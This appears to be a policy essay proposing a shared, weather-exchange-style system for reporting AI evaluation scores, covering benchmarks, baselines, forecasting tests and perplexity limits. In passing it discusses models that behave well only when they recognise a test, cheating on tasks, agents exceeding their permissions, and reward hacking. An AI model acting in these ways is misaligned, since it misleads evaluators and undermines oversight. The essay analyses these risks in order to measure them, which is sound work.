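The mandatory set of benchmarks matters most, because developers can currently choose different benchmarks for each launch. The set has to be small, since a single run of ARC-AGI-3 can cost tens of thousands of dollars. A reasonable start would be reasoning tasks, software tasks, forecasting questions, and a test of whether an agent stays within its permissions. Every developer would use the same harness. Developers could also add clearly labelled results from their own setups and publish any other results they liked.

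The collector could use a frozen open-weight model as the baseline, since anyone can download and run one. If the frozen model's score changes by more than chance would explain, the cause must be the tasks, the harness or the grading. ECMWF keeps making forecasts with the frozen ERA5 system for a similar reason. Suppose a new model's score rises from 60 to 66 per cent in a month, while the frozen model's rises from 30 to 35 per cent. Most of the new model's gain then probably comes from easier tasks.

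Monthly reporting would be useful even when a developer has released nothing new, because the company hosting a model can change how the model runs without renaming it. But WMO's yearly notice of changes would be far too slow for models that change as quickly as the one SecureBio tested.

ECMWF can both compete in the weather exchange and collect the results, partly because outsiders can check many of the forecasts. An AI developer that collected evaluation scores would receive its rivals' results, perhaps for products they had not yet released. A neutral collector is therefore more important for AI than for weather.

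### A sample monthly record

The table shows an invented record for one test of one model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Month and record version | November 2026, version 2 |
| Reason for correction | Version 1 left out four tasks on which every attempt crashed |
| Developer and model | Example Labs, Model E-4 |
| Exact model version | e4-2026-11-09, as sold to the public |
| Changes since October | New safety filter from 9 November, no retraining |
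| Host | Developer's own service |
| Test | Software tasks, edition 3.1, 200 private tasks |
| Who ran it | The collector |
| Setup | Standard harness 2.0, code allowed, no internet |
| Effort and budget | High effort, at most $5 per attempt |
| Attempts | Five per task, all reported |
| Grading | Automatic, program version 3.1.2 |
| Tasks solved 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times | 40, 10, 10, 15, 25 and 100 |
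| Crashes and attempts over budget | 31, counted as failures |
| Suspected cheating | 3 attempts, counted as failures |
| Signs of test awareness | 64 of 1,000 attempts |
| Frozen baseline model | 212 of 1,000 attempts solved (209 in October) |
| Total cost | $2,870 |
| Missing mandatory tests | None |

A user can calculate from the counts that the model succeeded in 67.5 per cent of all attempts. It solved 80 per cent of the tasks at least once, but only 50 per cent on every attempt. A developer could put any of these figures on a launch page, and readers could see how it related to the others. The correction also affects the average, which would have been 68.9 per cent without the four tasks that crashed.

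Readers can also use the counts to calculate an accurate margin of error. A model that solves a task once will often solve it again, so the margin has to be based on the 200 tasks rather than the 1,000 attempts. This gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.6 percentage points either way. Treating the attempts as independent would understate it as 2.9 points.

An attached file would list the results for each task under a code number. Users could then compare two models task by task without seeing the questions.

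### Replacing a worn-out test

When a weather centre changes its scoring rules, it can multiply its old errors by a fixed factor to continue the series. This doesn't work well for percentages close to 100. A better method uses the log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the share of tasks solved.

Suppose three models score 92, 95 and 97 per cent on an old test and 30, 45 and 60 per cent on its replacement. Their log-odds fall by 3.3, 3.1 and 3.1, or about 3.2 on average. With the same average drop, an earlier model that scored 90 per cent on the old test would have scored about 27 per cent on the new one, and it can stay on the chart with that score as an estimate.

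If the collector introduces a replacement test too late, the link between the two tests is weak. On a 200-task test, scores of 98 and 99 per cent differ by only two tasks, so chance has a large effect on the conversion. The collector should therefore introduce the replacement well before the best models reach the top of the scale, perhaps when a model first passes 80 per cent.

Epoch AI, a research group, already combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists each model's version, date, score and confidence interval. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scores 154, with an interval from about 152 to 158.

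### Where the comparison is weakest

Each day's weather is a new test that no forecaster could have seen in advance, whereas a fixed AI test leaks and becomes too easy. An exchange doesn't need fixed tests, because the collector could use each batch of tasks for one month and then publish it so that outsiders could look for mistakes. The frozen model's scores would show whether a batch was unusually hard. However, at 200 new tasks a month, experts would have to write and check 2,400 a year. It would be cheaper to use tasks that arise anyway, such as newly reported software bugs and questions about future events.

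Fresh tasks do not help if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Weather centres have not had to solve this problem, because the atmosphere does not react to being measured. But they check their forecasts against what happens later, and AI developers could do the same. Before a release, the developer would predict how often the model will exceed its permissions in ordinary work. Afterwards, an auditor would count how often it did so in a random sample of real sessions.

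Suppose the developer predicts a rate of 0.2 per cent from its tests, and the auditor finds 90 cases in 10,000 sessions. The estimated real rate is then 0.9 per cent, give or take 0.2 points, which is more than four times the prediction. Comparing the prediction with the audited rate would be verification in the meteorological sense. The method is limited because auditors can overlook cases, users have a right to privacy, and nobody can wait for catastrophes to happen in order to measure their likelihood.

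Competition is a more practical obstacle. Weather centres are mostly public bodies that already depend on one another's observations, whereas AI developers have trade secrets, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates. METR, an independent evaluator, had unusually deep access to Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information it removed could help other developers advance faster.

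But a score reveals much less than a description of how a developer built the model. Once a model is on sale, rivals can buy access and test it themselves, so an exchange could begin with released models. For unreleased models, the collector could withhold the results until launch. The exchange could also adopt a rule from METR's agreement, which allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

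American developers have also accepted some common commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. WMO's exchange has no penalties either and relies largely on missing results showing as gaps in its charts. A weather centre rarely loses customers because of a bad month, but an AI developer may lose them because of a bad score, so an AI exchange will probably have more missing results.

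The hardest objection to answer is that safety has no equivalent of 500 hPa height. Meteorologists agree on what that height is and roughly how to measure it. "Safety" covers many things, from refusing dangerous requests to staying within permissions, and an average of them would mean little. An exchange would have to choose narrow quantities and define each one so that two testers could apply the definition in the same way.

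Even a narrow score can mislead on its own. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, Anthropic's automated audit gave four recent models these scores for misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better:

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

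Fable 5.2 had the best score but also showed the most test awareness. Its score may reflect better behavior or just a greater ability to detect tests. A score exchange should therefore publish both measurements together, just as weather forecasters need a measure of forecast activity alongside RMSE. Even then, good results would show only that testers had not found certain problems.

### Forecasting questions as the closest match

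Of AI evaluations, questions about future events are the most similar to weather forecasting. The answers don't exist yet, so they can't leak. The model gives a probability, and the tester waits for the outcome and applies a proper score. With enough questions, the tester can enter the results directly in a reliability table.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. It generates some questions automatically from data such as economic statistics and takes others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by summer 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, became the first named system to rank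 above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

The wait for outcomes is manageable. A system appears on the main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts. A preliminary ranking, which uses only the automatically generated questions, typically appears after about ten days.

The baseline is a bigger problem. The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round for autumn 2026.

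*The copier line*, a critique of ForecastBench, found that the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their adjusted score had not changed since July 2024. The index fell because the value used to rescale it rose by 36.9 per cent. A new climatology causes the same kind of break in a series of anomaly correlations. The collector could repair such a break by recalculating the whole series.

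The critique also suggests a better baseline, the current market price. ForecastBench showed entrants this price, but 442 of the 527 forecasters (84 per cent) scored worse than they would have by copying it, and none demonstrably beat it. A score exchange should always publish the score of the copied price, which plays the same role as a persistence forecast in meteorology.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a similar project, described in *FutureEval* (2026). One leaderboard compares major AI models using the same fixed prompt, while separate tournaments let developers enter forecasting bots of their own design. An exchange could likewise compare models separately from complete systems.

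Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters, working as a team, with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means that the bots did worse:

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

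The bots have clearly improved since mid-2025, but the summer result is very uncertain. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true gap could be anywhere up to about 6 points in favour of either the professionals or the bots. Bots in general had not caught up. A team of all 274 scored −12.1, and the four best individual forecasters were all human.

The wide interval shows a great advantage of the weather exchange, which compares forecasts at thousands of grid points every day. A forecasting tournament may have only a few hundred questions in a season, and many of them are related because one election or war can decide several at once. Forecasting also tests only one ability. A model can give reliable probabilities and still write poor code or exceed its permissions, so although forecasting questions belong in the mandatory set, they cannot replace the rest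 of it.

### The perplexity proposal

A recent proposal from OpenAI would use a score similar to those in the weather exchange. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to Kaplan's (2026) summary of the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

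A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The tester looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

Log-perplexity = −(1/n) Σ ln p

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave each one. If the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3, or 0.77. Lower values are better, and log-perplexity is a proper score, like the Brier score.

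Developers measure log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a huge amount of text. The measurement does not cover the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

OpenAI published perplexity figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cautions that the sample was small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. That change may have distorted the earlier part of the trend, but it came too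 early to explain the acceleration in 2026.

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. According to 机器之心, Claude Fable 5.2 had a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761. This does not show that Anthropic's model predicts text better, because OpenAI used its own private code, which Anthropic does not have.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to it as the basis for a limit. One reason is that it misses gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives these figures for OpenAI models, using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

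| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also contrasts GPT-4o with o3 and attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Kaplan adds that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave.

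Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the figure at almost no commercial cost, since customers do not pay for low loss. A developer facing a limit wants its model to look worse than it is, whereas a weather forecasting centre wants its scores to look good.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing it, yet could still be extremely capable. They expect manipulation to be subtler in practice and want auditors to read the training programs and data. They still support a limit on pre-training perplexity because they think people would notice gross manipulation and could then improve the rules.

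This is a good argument for exchanging the figures before attaching limits to them. Developers would have less reason to distort a figure that triggers no restriction, and a few years of honestly reported data would make later manipulation easier to spot. The drawback is delay, which people who want to slow AI development now would not accept.

### Making perplexity figures comparable

Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared text dataset. It should contain many kinds of writing, since a model that predicts code well may do worse on medical notes or legal judgments. The *Paloma* benchmark (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a precedent. It measures perplexity separately for hundreds of types of text.

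Each month, the collector could also add text written after the models finished training. Like tomorrow's weather, this text could not have been in the training data. A fixed, secret sample would still be necessary to follow trends, because one month's text may be easier to predict than another's.

A model probably predicts text better when an earlier model from the same developer wrote it, much as a weather forecast scores better against its own centre's analysis. If OpenAI's models wrote some of the code in OpenAI's sample, its models may score better on that sample for this reason. The collector should use text from known human authors where possible, and report results on AI-written text separately.

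**A common unit.** Developers divide text into tokens differently, so an average per token depends on the method. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by first multiplying each model's log-perplexity by its number of tokens:

Total loss = number of tokens × log-perplexity

Suppose a passage is 4,000 bytes long. Model A divides it into 1,000 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80, for a total loss of 800. Model B divides it into 800 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.90, for a total loss of 720. Model B has a higher loss per token but predicted the passage better, because its total loss is lower. Dividing both totals by the number of bytes gives 0.20 for A and 0.18 for B. Every model's result can be converted to bytes, so they provide a common basis for comparison, as the 1.5° grid does in weather forecasting.

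The exchange would need common rules for how much earlier text a model sees before each prediction, how the text is formatted, and when in training the developer measures the loss. Developers should submit the total loss and the number of tokens for every document. Users could then calculate their own averages and easily find a sudden jump on documents containing the letter Z.

The same record should include results after reinforcement learning, measured under equal conditions. On Anthropic's index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. But 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the form available to the public. The three-point gap is also small, given that Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro is nearly seven points wide.

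**Trusted testers.** Developers usually keep the pretrained version of a model private, and a collector that sent its secret text to them would risk a leak. Outside evaluators working inside the company could instead run the test, send the totals to the collector and delete the text. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed such evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. According to 机器之心, OpenAI has made a similar commitment.

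They could also confirm the three things Anthropic proposes to report about itself: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These figures describe a company, not a model, so they belong in a separate record.

### Who could act as lead centre

Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki's proposal does not name anyone to judge compliance. An AI exchange could follow the weather exchange and divide the work between a body that writes the rules and several that collect the scores.

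NAAIMES is the most natural body to write the rules, because its members are government institutes and it has already published a testing guide. But it cannot make companies take part, and China is not a member. The collector can run any open-weight model itself, including Chinese ones, which makes China's absence less of a problem.

Epoch AI would be a good first collector for ordinary capability tests because it already maintains a table of models, versions and uncertainties. It would need to publish its funding sources and accept outside checks. The Forecasting Research Institute or Metaculus could handle forecasting questions. A government institute such as UK AISI would be a better collector for secret safety tests and perplexity measurements, since it already tests models before release and can protect sensitive material.

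A pilot could start with five released models, one test from each part of the mandatory set and six monthly records. The collector could run it without the developers' permission, as ECMWF did when it collected other centres' rain forecasts before the centres had agreed on an exchange. Developers would then have at least one reason to join, since they could correct any errors in the results.
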